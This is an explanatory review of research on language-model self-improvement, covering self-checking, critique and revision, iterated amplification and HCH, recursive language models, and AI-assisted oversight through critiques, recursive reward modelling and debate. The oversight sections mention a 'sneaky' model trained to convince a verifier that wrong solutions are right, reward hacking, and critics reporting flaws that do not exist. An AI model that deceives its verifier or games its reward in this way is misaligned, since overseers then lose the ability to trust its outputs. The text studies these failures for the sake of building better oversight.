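The same pattern appeared in large commercial models. On basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, accepted 80% of right scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. By the filtering formula, 87% of the scores it accepted would be right. That is probably optimistic, because the researchers supplied the wrong scores, and a model may find its own mistakes more convincing.

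When Davidson and colleagues retrained the models with the new answer to a question after the facts had changed, the models produced the new answer but still accepted the old one too. The new training text did not include a statement that the old answer was now wrong. A self-checking filter built on such a model would let outdated answers through.

### Critique and revision

A checker that finds a mistake can do more than reject the answer. It can describe the mistake and let the model try again. Revision can also spoil an answer that was right, so the result depends on two rates. If revision breaks a share c of the right answers and repairs a share r of the wrong ones, the new accuracy is

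p · (1 − c) + (1 − p) · r

Qi and colleagues found that the 4B model initially answered 59 of 100 sampled puzzles correctly. One revision made 12 of those answers wrong and corrected 27 of the other 41, which left 74 right. At the same rates, revision would lower the accuracy of a model that started at 90% to 78%, because there would be many right answers to make wrong and few wrong ones to correct. The 1B model made about as many right answers wrong as it corrected, especially on harder puzzles.

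Improvement tends to stall when a model repeats the process many times. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, studied loops of up to 20 rounds, in which a checker either accepts a solution or returns it with comments. When an untrained model checked its own solutions, its ratings rose from round to round, but the solutions' accuracy stagnated.

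Their remedy relies on the observation that a model finds a mistake more easily when it can compare the attempt with a correct solution. They gave one copy of the model the reference solution and had it write comments on an attempt. They then trained a second copy to write the same comments without seeing the reference, and trained it further by rewarding correct verdicts. The resulting checker worked without references.

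They tested the method on problems that the 8B model Qwen3-8B rarely or never solved. For the "hardest" group, it had failed in all of 32 attempts, and for the "hard" group, it had succeeded in fewer than 20%. The results on science questions were the most dramatic:

| Solver and checker | Hardest | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no checking | 1.5% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained self-checking | 2.1% | 11.4% |
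| Qwen3-8B, trained checker | 21.0% | 42.4% |

The gains were smaller on mathematics. The model scored 27.4% on the hard group with the trained checker and 20.6% with the untrained one. Qwen3-32B, a model four times larger, scored 17.8% with no checking, but this comparison favors the smaller model because it had up to 20 rounds of comments and revisions for each problem.

Part of the benefit came from the comments themselves. In one test, the researchers replaced the checker's verdicts with the true ones, so only the comments differed. On the hard mathematics problems, comments from the untrained model gave 5.2 points more than a bare statement that the solution seemed wrong, and comments from the trained checker added another 3.2 points.

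Wu and Raghunathan also compared revision with best-of-n, matching r rounds of revision with r + 1 separate attempts. Revision worked better for the original model, but best-of-n worked better for a version trained with standard reinforcement learning, which rewards only the first attempt and gives the model no practice in using comments. The trained checker improved both procedures in every case.

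The name "self-trained" could mislead, because the training used reference solutions, even though no stronger model or human grader wrote the comments. The untrained rows in the table show how the model did entirely by itself, and in those rows checking made almost no difference.

### Training on self-checked answers

Lee and Liang ran the whole loop without reference solutions in the training data. They took about 53,000 mathematics questions, 26,000 science questions and 9,000 programming questions from a public collection and discarded the answers that came with them. A Qwen3 model wrote eight solutions to each question and then put each solution through three checks:

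1. The model reads only the solution, guesses what question it answers, and compares the guess with the real question.
2. The model looks for errors of fact, arithmetic or logic.
3. The model decides whether the solution is complete and correct.

The model repeated every check five times, and a solution had to pass each time. For each question, the researchers kept the first solution that passed, then fine-tuned the model on the resulting set.

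Since the first check takes two calls to the model, each solution can require 20 checking calls. With eight solutions, each question takes up to 168 calls in total, or almost nine million for the mathematics set. The trained model then needs only one call per question.

The results for the 4B model, with single attempts at test questions, were as follows:

| Test | Starting model | Trained on unfiltered answers | Trained on self-checked answers |
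|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 59.3% | 62.3% | 69.3% |
| HMMT (mathematics) | 39.3% | 41.0% | 46.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 50.8% | 56.1% | 60.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (science) | 8.5% | 9.7% | 10.0% |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 45.1% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 37.5% | 36.4% | 41.9% |

The average gain from self-checked answers was 8.4 points in mathematics, 5.6 in science and 4.2 in programming. (The paper's abstract gives roughly double these figures because it adds the gains on the two tests in each field.)

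Training on unfiltered answers hurt performance only in programming, and in mathematics and science it gave part of the gain. The researchers removed answers with unfinished reasoning or no final result from even the "unfiltered" set, so training on it may have helped by teaching the model to finish its work within the token limit.

The form of the check mattered as well as the number of repetitions. When the model only judged whether each solution was correct, again five times, the average gain in mathematics fell from 8.4 points to 4.9. Keeping every accepted solution instead of only the first also lowered the gain to 4.9, perhaps because easy questions tend to have many accepted solutions and so made up more of the training set.

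Stricter checking helped only when there were enough candidate solutions. With one solution per question, raising the number of repetitions from three to five lowered the gain on both mathematics tests. With eight solutions, the same change raised the AIME score from 61.0% to 69.3%. That jump is suspiciously large for such a small change in the filter, and the AIME has few questions, so the pattern is noisy.

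For distillation, the most relevant comparison is between the trained model and the original model with its full checking procedure. The original 4B model scored 68.0% on AIME and 45.3% on HMMT using up to 168 calls per question. The trained model scored slightly higher on both with one call. At 8B, the trained model scored lower than the checking procedure on AIME (64.7% against 67.7%) but higher on HMMT (48.7% against 47.0%). Training therefore kept most or all of the gain from the extra computation. The researchers used tests with known answers to choose which saved version of each model to report, a small exception to the rule that the model learns without an answer key.

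### Self-checking against an answer key

Qi and colleagues asked how much better training a model on its own verdicts would work if those verdicts were always right. Each model wrote eight solutions per puzzle and judged each one 16 times, which took 136 calls per puzzle. The researchers then paired solutions the model had accepted with ones it had rejected, and trained it to prefer the accepted ones. In a second version, each pair consisted of a rejected solution and an accepted revision written after a critique. In a third, an answer key supplied the verdicts. All training puzzles involved two or three people, while the test puzzles involved between two and eight.

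| Source of the training signal | 1B model | 4B model | 12B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.8% | 31.0% | 47.5% |
| Own verdicts (best of four thresholds) | 8.4% | 40.7% | 51.1% |
| Own critique and revision | 7.8% | 42.2% | 52.8% |
| Answer key | 12.5% | 46.6% | 53.6% |

The 1B model could hardly improve itself, and three of the four thresholds made it worse. Critique and revision captured 72% of the improvement possible with the answer key at 4B, and 87% at 12B. The last difference, 0.8 points, is within the variation between runs.

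This trend is encouraging for self-checking, but the easy training puzzles may exaggerate it. The 12B model already solved 78% of puzzles with two or three people, so it had little to gain even from a perfect answer key. When the researchers gave the 4B model a second stage of training on puzzles with four or five people, it reached 53.3% with the answer key and 44.8% with its own verdicts. The gap between the two methods had grown from 5.9 points to 8.5. Three rounds of training on its own verdicts took the 4B model to 44.1%, still below a single round with the key.

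Results outside the puzzles were weaker. The 4B model trained on its own verdicts about a broad set of reasoning questions, some of which have no answer that can be checked automatically. It then gained 1.6 points on a standard mathematics test and 2.9 on problems involving tables, but lost 0.2 on grade-school mathematics. Qi and colleagues suspect that the model cannot reliably distinguish sound open-ended reasoning from reasoning that only looks sound, though they note that the different mix of questions could also explain the weaker results.

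### New knowledge or easier access

In *Self-Improvement in Language Models: The Sharpening Mechanism* (2024), Audrey Huang and colleagues proposed an account of what such training does. On this account, a model scores some of its possible answers higher than others but does not reliably produce the highest-scoring ones. Self-training "sharpens" the model's distribution by concentrating probability on those answers, so that one attempt finds what previously required generating and judging many attempts.

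If that is all that happens, training should raise the score on single attempts but not the share of problems that the model can solve at least once in many attempts. Qi and colleagues tested this with 32 attempts per problem:

| 4B model | Puzzles, one attempt | Puzzles, 32 attempts | Mathematics, one attempt | Mathematics, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.0% | 78.0% | 75.8% | 93.8% |
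| After one round | 40.7% | 77.4% | 77.4% | 94.2% |
| After three rounds | 44.1% | 78.8% | 78.3% | 94.0% |

The single-attempt scores rose and the others barely moved, as the sharpening account predicts. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* found something similar in its artificial language, where the starting model overtook the trained one once both had enough attempts.

However, the puzzle figures are weaker evidence than they look. A puzzle with three people has only eight possible answers, so 32 random guesses would almost certainly include the right one. Random guessing would score about 60% by this measure, averaged over all the puzzle sizes. Much of the 78% may therefore be luck, which could hide a real change in what the model can work out. The mathematics test is harder to pass by guessing, but a score of 94% leaves little room to improve.

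Without outside input, everything in the training data comes from the model, the list of questions and chance. Training on such data cannot teach the model the score of a basketball game that left no trace in the model. At best, it can enable the model to state a fact that it could previously only recognise. Reasoning, however, can produce new conclusions from known premises. A mathematician who has the proof of a theorem can do things that one with only the axioms cannot, even though the theorem follows from those axioms. If a model works out a hard result with a great deal of computation and then learns to produce it directly, the next round can start from that result. The sharpening account does not rule this out, provided the model has some chance of finding the result and can recognise it as correct.

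The best evidence that a model can go further comes from experiments that add outside information. Wu and Raghunathan took a version of Qwen3-8B that had stopped improving under standard reinforcement learning and continued its training in the loop of comments and revisions, with a reward for correct final answers. Its score on first attempts, with no checker present, rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on the hard mathematics problems and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest. The same amount of extra standard training gave no gain. When the model wrote its own comments and never saw a reference solution, its average score over the two groups still rose from 23.7% to 29.8%, although an answer key determined which final answers earned the reward.

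## Dividing a task among copies of the model

In voting, best-of-n and revision, every copy of the model works on the whole question. Iterated amplification splits the question, so each copy handles one part and a human coordinator combines the replies. Together, the copies might answer questions that a single copy would fail to answer however often it tried, provided hard questions can be divided into parts that separate copies can answer.

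### The algorithm

Christiano and colleagues call the human expert H and the model X. H asks subquestions one at a time, so each can depend on the answers to earlier ones. An independent copy of X answers each subquestion. After a fixed number of subquestions, H writes the final answer.

X needs far more training examples than a person could produce this way, so a separate model, H′, learns to imitate H. This is easier than learning the whole task, because H′ only has to choose subquestions and combine replies. Four processes run at the same time:

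1. H answers some questions with X's help, and the system records every subquestion, reply and final answer.
2. H′ trains on these records to predict what H does next.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help.
4. X trains on the resulting pairs of questions and final answers.

The pairs don't include the subquestions, so X may reach the team's answers in a different way. H has to keep contributing records because X's replies change as it improves and H′ must learn to handle the new replies.

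### A worked example

One task in the 2018 paper was to compute powers of a permutation. For example, eight people in numbered seats could change places according to a rule σ. The person in seat 1 moves to seat 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 2, 2 to 6, 6 to 4 and 4 to 1, while 7 and 8 swap. The rule is a permutation because no two people end up in the same seat. Here σ(1) = 3, and σ⁵(1) is the seat that the person from seat 1 occupies after five moves.

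H can look up any single move. For longer sequences, H splits the moves in half:

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

At the first level, H answers questions about two or three moves by looking them up, without X's help. For example, σ²(1) = σ(3) = 5 and σ²(5) = σ(2) = 6. After training on many such answers, X can give them directly.

At the second level, H can answer questions about four to seven moves. To find σ⁵(1), H asks X for σ²(1) and gets 5, asks for σ²(5) and gets 6, then looks up σ(6) and answers 4. X trains on the question "σ⁵(1)?" with the answer 4, without the intermediate results 5 and 6.

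The team then uses the same three steps for sequences of 15 moves, then 31, and finally 63, the longest in the experiment. It computes σ⁶³(x) in three steps, rather than the 63 needed to look up each move, because X has already learned to handle shorter sequences. As a result, X's mistakes on short sequences carry over to longer ones.

### What the 2018 experiments found

The researchers trained X on five tasks of this type, making the problems larger whenever X predicted at least 85% of the team's answers. H was a hand-coded program instead of a person.

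| Task | What X has to find | Queries to H |
|---|---|---|
| Expression evaluation | The value of a variable defined in terms of other variables | 6,000 |
| Permutation powering | The position of an item after up to 63 moves | 7,000 |
| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all inputs that match a pattern | 10,000 |
| Union find | The label of the connected group that contains a given point | 20,000 |
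| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network | 24,000 |

Supervised learning from correct answers needed tens of millions of examples. Iterated amplification reached similar results with at worst a modest slowdown, although X received correct answers only through the team. It used about twice as much computation per question, because producing the data took roughly as much computation as training on it. Each answer required between three and ten calls to X and H′, and X trained on it about ten times.

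X needed millions of examples, but H′ and the copies generated them, which reduced the expert work to thousands of queries to H. A query to H is also more useful than a correct answer because it shows a step of a method that works, so the programmers had, in effect, given the system a correct algorithm in small pieces.

On the permutation task, X was always somewhat less accurate than the amplified system it was imitating. The amplified system was slightly less accurate at each level than X was at the level below, because it needed several correct replies from X to produce one answer.

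The decomposition for the shortest-path task is more surprising because the subquestions are no smaller than the original question. To find the first step from one point to another, H asks X for a suggestion, gets a second candidate that may be a random neighbouring point, and keeps whichever seems closer to the destination. X's early suggestions are useless, but repeated comparison improves them. This process is more like the search in a game-playing program than a division of labour.

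The experiments did not test whether people can divide real tasks, or whether H′ could learn to imitate the untidy ways they would do it. X must practise every kind of subquestion that H might ask. The toy tasks avoided this difficulty because their subquestions look much like the original questions, but for a broader task someone would have to assemble a suitable range of subquestions.

### The limit of endless consultation

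Christiano also described an idealised version of the process, which he named HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". Suppose a man named Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. Hugh can then consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on without end.

Iterated amplification approaches HCH if training is perfect. If the first model answers nothing, amplifying it gives H working alone, and amplifying the result gives H with assistants who are each as good as H alone. Each further round adds a level to the tree. If everyone above the bottom level asks ten subquestions, a tree with five levels contains 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,111 people. If each of them works for one day, the answer draws on about 30 years of work.

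The copies also need a rule for stopping. If Hugh always passes his question on unchanged, so does every copy, and nobody answers it. One solution would be to attach a budget to each question and make every copy divide what remains of it among its subquestions.

Nobody can build HCH, because no machine imitates a person perfectly. Christiano therefore defined a version in which a real prediction algorithm takes the machine's place, and noted that it cannot be more capable than the algorithm. The ideal is still useful for finding limits. If even HCH could not do a task, then further rounds of training with the same person and the same method of consultation would not be expected to achieve it either. (Whether such a tree would still pursue Hugh's aims is a separate dispute.)

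### Reachability and obstructions

To describe these limits, Christiano defined what it means for one policy to be reachable from another. Write A⁺ for the amplified version of a policy A, and A ⪰ C if we would be at least as happy with A as with C in any situation likely to arise. Then C is reachable from A if either of these holds:

- A⁺ ⪰ C
- some intermediate policy B is reachable from A, and C is reachable from B.

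Policy C is reachable from policy A if a chain of policies leads from A to C and each one is no better than the amplified version of the one before it. A policy can be worse than that amplified version because training may lose part of the gain. Ideally, every policy would be reachable from one that does nothing.

An obstruction is a division of the policies into a lower and an upper group, where amplifying a policy from the lower group never produces a policy as good as any in the upper group. Suppose we could rank policies from 1 to 10, and amplification raised a policy by one rank at a time until it reached rank 6, then added nothing. Ranks 7 to 10 would be unreachable, so the line between 6 and 7 would be an obstruction.

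In Christiano's formal example, H's brain stores a random yes or no for every possible string of ones and zeros, and H can take in one digit per second. The only way to learn the answer for a string is to read H the whole string. A copy of H that works for one day can hear only 86,400 digits, so it would need more time to answer for a string of 100,000. Splitting the string among more copies does not help, because the answers for the parts carry no information about the answer for the whole.

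Christiano's other example, which is closer to ordinary work, is writing a very good textbook on general relativity using people who each have one day and have never encountered calculus. It may be impossible for any of them to understand the theory within a day. The understanding would then have to be spread across many people, who would still have to write individual sentences that explain the theory correctly. Christiano said this sounds hard, but he did not claim it is impossible.

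He also proposed giving the copies a large shared memory and letting them pass on references to stored material without reading it. The team could then work with far more text than any one copy could read. It is less clear whether this would help when an idea is slightly too complicated for any one copy to understand, which he considered the most interesting obstruction to study.

### How much decomposition has to help

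Dividing a task among copies of the model can be inefficient and still be worthwhile, because the team is needed only to produce training data. Christiano and his co-authors also think that copies of a model should be easier to organise than people. The copies can work one after another if the task is hard to do in parallel, and because each is trained only to solve its current problem, they have no careers or office politics to manage. Human organisations often outperform individuals despite these difficulties.

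The main illustration is choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. H might ask which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. Copies could divide the question of usefulness by identifying groups of passengers and judging how well each route serves them. A copy that reads all these findings should choose better than one that makes a snap judgement. H must also decide how to weigh present costs against later ones, and the hope is that X will learn such value judgements along with everything else.

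This is a good argument that one round would help, but a much weaker one that further rounds would keep helping. In the example with ten ranks, amplification works every time until rank 6, and no one could predict from its success at the lower ranks that it would stop. Similarly, a transit plan might improve with every added report, even though the best plan depends on an idea that occurs only to someone who understands the whole city.

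The comparison with organisations also has limits. Employees usually know what their project is for, talk to one another and build up expertise over years. An engineer who realises that she has been given the wrong problem can say so, while a copy given only its subquestion may have no way to detect the mistake. Extra labour helps only if the work can be divided. Where it can, defenders can argue that a team of copies has so much more labour available that it can check and repeat everything.

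### Tests with people

Factored cognition is the idea that people or models can do complex thinking by dividing it into small, self-contained pieces. The research organisation Ought (2018) built two web applications to study it in experiments with human participants. Mosaic arranged questions and subquestions in a tree. Relay imposed no such structure, so the researchers could see which strategies people came up with.

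*Solving math problems by relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes an experiment with 103 volunteer programmers. Each worked on a mathematical programming problem for ten minutes, then handed their notes and code to someone who had not seen the problem. One person working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes per problem. The volunteers started 40 problems and solved four, in 48 hours of total work.

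That comes to an average of 72 minutes per problem, within the range a single person would need. However, the work was unevenly spread, and 15 of the problems had at most five people in the chain. The longest chain, of 41 people, failed on a problem called Pandigital Step Numbers, where one line of the code contained a bug that nobody could find in ten minutes.

One participant recalled that reading the problem and the earlier notes sometimes took the whole ten minutes. Participants made progress more easily when someone had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which a newcomer could do without understanding the rest. The authors draw few conclusions, since the players were inexperienced and the problems, software or teams may have caused the difficulties. A chain of people who can all read the full problem is also quite different from a tree of copies that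 each see only part of it.

Ought (2020) tested a stricter division of labour on an easier job, judging arguments instead of solving problems. One person read a whole film review by Roger Ebert, wrote a claim about it that was either clearly true or clearly false, and supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations. Another reader added quotations to rebut the argument. Each judge, who had not read the review, then saw one step and rated how likely the claim or subclaim was given the evidence shown. The system accepted a claim only if every step passed.

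| Evidence available | Share of accepted claims that were true | Share of true claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| Claim and quotations | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| Claim, subclaims and quotations | 91% | 42% | 69% |

These figures cover 49 arguments, of which 25 had false claims, so rejecting every one would have been right 51% of the time. The researchers also chose the settings for combining the judges' ratings after seeing the data. With other settings, accuracy on the most detailed arguments dropped to 55%. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step, and Ought could not tell whether adding subclaims had made a real difference.

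Cutting a review into short quotations can lose meaning that depends on reading the passages together. One false claim, for example, was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations described the activists as "rich kids" and "brats", which sounds like teenagers, but the reviewer meant immature adults. Evidence of their real ages was scattered through the review, and no short quotation could convey it. Another review might spend two paragraphs describing scenes that make a film avant-garde without using the word. Ought hoped that larger trees would help.

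### Summarising books

Language models made it possible to test the idea on longer texts. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise entire novels, although it could read only 2,048 tokens at a time. A program cut each book into sections. The model summarised the sections, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary was left. The same model worked at every level, and its input also included earlier summaries from the same level for context.

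People wrote example summaries and compared pairs of summaries written by the model. At the higher levels they worked from the model's summaries of the parts, so they could do this without reading the book. This is amplification in Christiano's sense, because the model helps the people who train it. The researchers estimate that without this help, each training example for a full book would have cost more than 50 times as much.

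The best version matched the quality of human summaries on about 5% of books. Most of its summaries included important events, but they often missed significant details or the broader context. In its best summary of Barack Obama's memoir, a version trained only on demonstrations introduced someone called Laura, who has breast cancer, without explaining who she is. A detail like this may matter within one section but make no sense in a summary of the whole book.

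The program always divided the text in the same way, which also made the test easier, because neither people nor the model had to work out which subquestions to ask. Wu and colleagues say it is an open question how far natural tasks can be decomposed.

### Models that call copies of themselves

More recent systems let the model choose how to divide the task. In Zhang, Kraska and Khattab's *Recursive Language Models* (2025), a programming environment stores the user's text as a variable. The main copy of the model first receives only basic information about the text, such as its length and opening words. It then writes code to examine the text, cut it up and send the pieces to other copies. Because the code can contain loops, a few lines can call other copies thousands of times. The code stores the results in more variables, so they don't fill up the main copy's context, the limited amount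 of text it can read at once.

The experiments varied the recursion depth. At depth 0, the model can run code but cannot call other copies. At depth 1, it can call copies that only answer, and at greater depths those copies can call other copies. One test, OOLONG, requires the model to classify nearly every entry in a long list and combine the results. A harder version, OOLONG-Pairs, requires it to consider nearly every pair of entries.

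| Model and test | No code or calls | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, OOLONG | 44.0% | 36.0% | 56.0% | 56.5% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5, OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1% | 43.9% | 58.0% | 65.5% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | 36.0% | 43.5% | 48.0% | 26.0% | 32.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1% | 17.3% | 23.1% | 19.0% | 21.1% |

On OOLONG-Pairs, GPT-5 got most of its improvement from code alone. On OOLONG, code alone made it worse, and the gain came from calling other models. GPT-5 delegated to the cheaper GPT-5-mini rather than to exact copies of itself. Deeper recursion helped GPT-5 considerably on OOLONG-Pairs and hurt Qwen3-Coder on the simpler OOLONG. Qwen3-Coder often made syntax errors, and letting its copies write code too gave them more chances to fail. OOLONG has only 50 questions and OOLONG-Pairs only 20, so differences of a few points mean little.

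Recursion was also not always best. On a search task involving 1,000 documents, an ordinary coding agent that used GPT-5 and kept the text in a file scored 94.0%, slightly more than any recursive version.

A further test used problems made of many interdependent steps, for which finding a good division matters more. GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% of them on its own, 50.6% at recursion depth 1, and 65.6% with human-written hints on how to divide the problems. The effect varied sharply by subject. In mathematics, recursion without hints lowered the score from 26.0% to 5.6%, while hints raised it to 32.0%. In computer science, the score fell from 40.4% to 11.0% without hints and rose to 46.0% with them. The model could handle the parts once it was told how to find them, so H's job of dividing the problem was harder here than solving the parts.

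Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated some of these experiments with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, using 20 questions per condition:

| Model and test | On its own | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2, finding one hidden phrase | 100% | 85% | 70% |
| Kimi K2, finding one hidden phrase | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| DeepSeek v3.2, OOLONG | 0% | 42.1% | 33.7% |
| Kimi K2, OOLONG | 86.6% | 60.0% | 55.0% |

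Kimi K2 was already good at OOLONG, and recursion made it much worse. DeepSeek's score rose from 0% to 42.1% with recursion, but much of that gain may come from formatting. Wang notes that in an early run that scored 0%, the model found the right answers but lost the points for writing long explanations instead of using the required format. Recursion was also slow, and DeepSeek's average time to find a phrase rose from 3.6 seconds to 344.5 at depth 2.

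A copy can answer the wrong question when it loses track of the task. In one case, the model was supposed to find "magic numbers" hidden in a text. At depth 2, DeepSeek instead listed 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which physicists call magic numbers because atomic nuclei with that many protons or neutrons are especially stable. That answer would be reasonable if the question had come without the text.

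The theoretical case for recursion is stronger than these results. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) studies a model that can open a fresh context for a subtask and return only the answer. If each context has room S(n) for a problem of size n, the model can solve problems that need a number of steps exponential in S(n). A model that keeps all its work in one context would need an exponentially longer context. In the permutation task, for example, each copy needs to remember only a few numbers, yet five levels cover 63 moves and 20 levels would cover about two million. The theorem shows what such a model could compute with the right instructions, but it doesn't guarantee that training would find them.

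### Training on recursive work

Most of these systems use recursion every time they answer, whereas iterated amplification is meant to train the result back into X. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab took a step toward this. They had the large Qwen3-Coder coordinate copies of the much smaller Qwen3-8B, then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,000 filtered records of the coordinator's work. When the small model coordinated copies of itself, it did better on the four main tests than before fine-tuning, by a median of 28%, and ran more than three times faster.

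In the 2018 paper's terms, this trained H′ but not X. The small model became better at dividing questions but still had to call its copies for every answer. The demonstrations also came from a stronger model, so the gain does not show that a model can improve itself. In a separate experiment, the researchers used automatic rewards to train a 4-billion-parameter model to coordinate its copies on texts of about 64,000 tokens. Its ability carried over to texts of a million tokens, but it still used the copies.

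*Recursive Language Models* trained only the coordinator because answering a subquestion is much like ordinary reasoning, which the model could already do. There may be another reason to keep the copies separate. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained two models on the same recursive calculations. One had the complete record of the work in its context at every step, and the other had only the current subtask. For add(square(double(2)), 1), calculated modulo 10, the second model would work out double(2) in a separate context and return only the 4.

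The model that saw the complete record needed more data than the model that saw one subtask at a time, but it eventually did as well on new problems of the same kind as the training problems. Its accuracy collapsed on problems whose records were only modestly longer than those in training, while the other model remained accurate. Seeing the complete record had made it possible to learn shortcuts, such as copying an intermediate result that always equaled the final answer in the training data instead of doing the remaining calculation.

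This result depends on each subtask's description containing everything needed to solve it, which is true of arithmetic but not of much other work. It was not true of the film reviews, where the meaning of "kids" depended on the rest of the text. Even where the condition holds, the result raises a doubt about distillation. Christiano and his co-authors considered it an advantage that X can find its own, more holistic way to the answer instead of following H's decomposition. That freedom could also let X learn a shortcut that matches the team's answers throughout training but fails on longer problems.

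## Human judges assisted by AI

In iterated amplification, copies of the model help a person write an answer, but they can also help a person judge answers. The model writes several answers, some perhaps better than anything a person could write alone, and AI assistants help the judge decide which to keep. Researchers call this scalable oversight, or recursive oversight when each generation of assistants helps people train the next. The model, the assistants and the judge together form an amplified system, and the answers it selects can serve as demonstrations.

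### When judging is easier than producing

The approach relies on evaluation being easier than generation, as Leike explained in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), a talk about his work at OpenAI. A programmer might need hours to find a bug in a long program. If an assistant points to the faulty line and supplies an input that makes the program fail, confirming the bug takes a minute. Checking the assistant's comment is easier than checking the program, and another assistant could help check the comment.

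An AI assistant that looks for mistakes helps judges more with rejecting answers than with accepting them. A judge can reject a proof after confirming one mistake, but accepting it requires confidence in every step. If the assistant reports no mistakes, it may have missed one.

Judging an answer is sometimes as hard as producing one. A solution to a mathematics problem may contain a faulty step and still end with the right number, so a judge who has to rule on the number, not the reasoning, may need to solve the problem from the beginning. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) describes this as a limitation of its experiments. For an economic policy or a research plan, there may be no quick test.

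### From verdicts to training data

Developers can use answers the judge accepts as demonstrations. If the judge ranks answers instead, developers can train a reward model to predict how highly the judge would score a new answer. They can then use the model's scores for reinforcement learning or to pick the best of many candidates. If someone corrects a faulty answer after reading a critique, developers can also use the corrected version as a demonstration.

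The more accurate judge does not always select the better demonstrations. Here are two hypothetical judges who each see a pool of candidates, half of them right:

| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Verdicts that are correct | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90% | 50% | 70% | 64% |
| Strict | 40% | 10% | 65% | 80% |

The strict judge makes more mistakes overall but selects a much cleaner training set, as long as the model can write enough candidates. More accurate judging therefore doesn't necessarily produce a better trained model, and most experiments have measured only the judging.

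### Recursive reward modelling

Leike and others proposed recursive reward modelling in 2018. As *Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises it, models that have learned to predict human preferences give feedback to other models, and increasingly capable reward models help train increasingly capable systems.

For example, developers might want a model to write histories of a war, each too long for a rater to check. Raters can still judge whether a summary of one chapter is faithful, or whether a document supports a particular sentence. The developers use these easier judgements to train one model to summarise and another to check sources. Raters then use both models to compare pairs of complete histories, and the developers use their rankings to train a reward model for history writing. The highest-scoring histories can become demonstrations. The resulting history-writing model might later help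 people judge something harder, such as a plan for preventing a future war.

Using AI to assist human judges divides up the work of judging an answer, whereas iterated amplification divides up the work of producing one. The book-summary project by Wu and colleagues came close to this kind of assisted judging in practice, because raters judged the summary of a whole book using model-written summaries of its parts.

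Guan and Hou (2026) point out in *When Debate Fails* that the method still needs correct labels at the lowest level, and that errors there may spread upwards. If the source checker cannot recognise forged documents, raters who rely on it will reward histories that cite them.

### Critiques for human raters

A simpler form of help is a written critique of the answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) recounts early results from Saunders and colleagues (2022), who found that model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries. Larger models were better critics, but their own answers were also harder to criticise, so a larger model does not automatically make oversight easier.

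At OpenAI, Leike's team trained a model to critique code. Annotators inserted bugs into ChatGPT's answers and recorded what they had done. The team then used human feedback to train the model to write helpful critiques of such answers. It missed fewer bugs than ChatGPT did, an improvement Leike thought comparable to using about 30 times more compute in the original training. However, the test bugs came from the same process as the training bugs, which made the test easier.

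The team also tested whether the critic made people more accurate. Participants judged whether model-written programs were correct, without running them or writing tests. They did better on average with the critic's help, but the difference was not statistically significant, and Leike considered the result inconclusive.

Another of the team's experiments made answers easier to judge. One model learned to solve grade-school math problems correctly and convince a small verifier, while a "sneaky" model learned to convince the verifier that wrong solutions were right. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. As training progressed, people with 45 seconds per problem became faster and more accurate at judging the solutions. When the researchers trained a model only to get the right answer, people became less accurate at judging its work. However, the model trained to write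 easily checked solutions ended up much worse at solving problems than the researchers thought it could have been.

### Debate before human judges

AI critics can report problems that don't exist as well as real ones. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, the judge hears both sides. Two models argue for different answers, and the judge decides which is right. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than to refute. Developers can use the verdict to reward the winning model or to select its answer as a demonstration.

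Debate can also reduce the judge's work. If two models disagree about the result of a 1,024-step calculation, the first states the intermediate result after step 512, and its opponent says which half contains the mistake. They then split that half in the same way, and after ten exchanges the judge has only one step to check. The 2018 paper proved that, with perfect play, a judge with limited computing time could settle any problem solvable with a moderate amount of memory, however long the full calculation. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2026) measures the judge's work by how much of the transcript the judge must inspect, and argues that this amount can be very small even for complex tasks.

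Early experiments with debate gave mixed results, which Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) review in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer questions about a text. Studies in 2023 and 2024 found that debate helped when the debaters could read a story that the judge could not see. A 2024 study without hidden information found no consistent advantage over answering directly. Some of the earlier benefit may therefore have come from debaters quoting useful passages.

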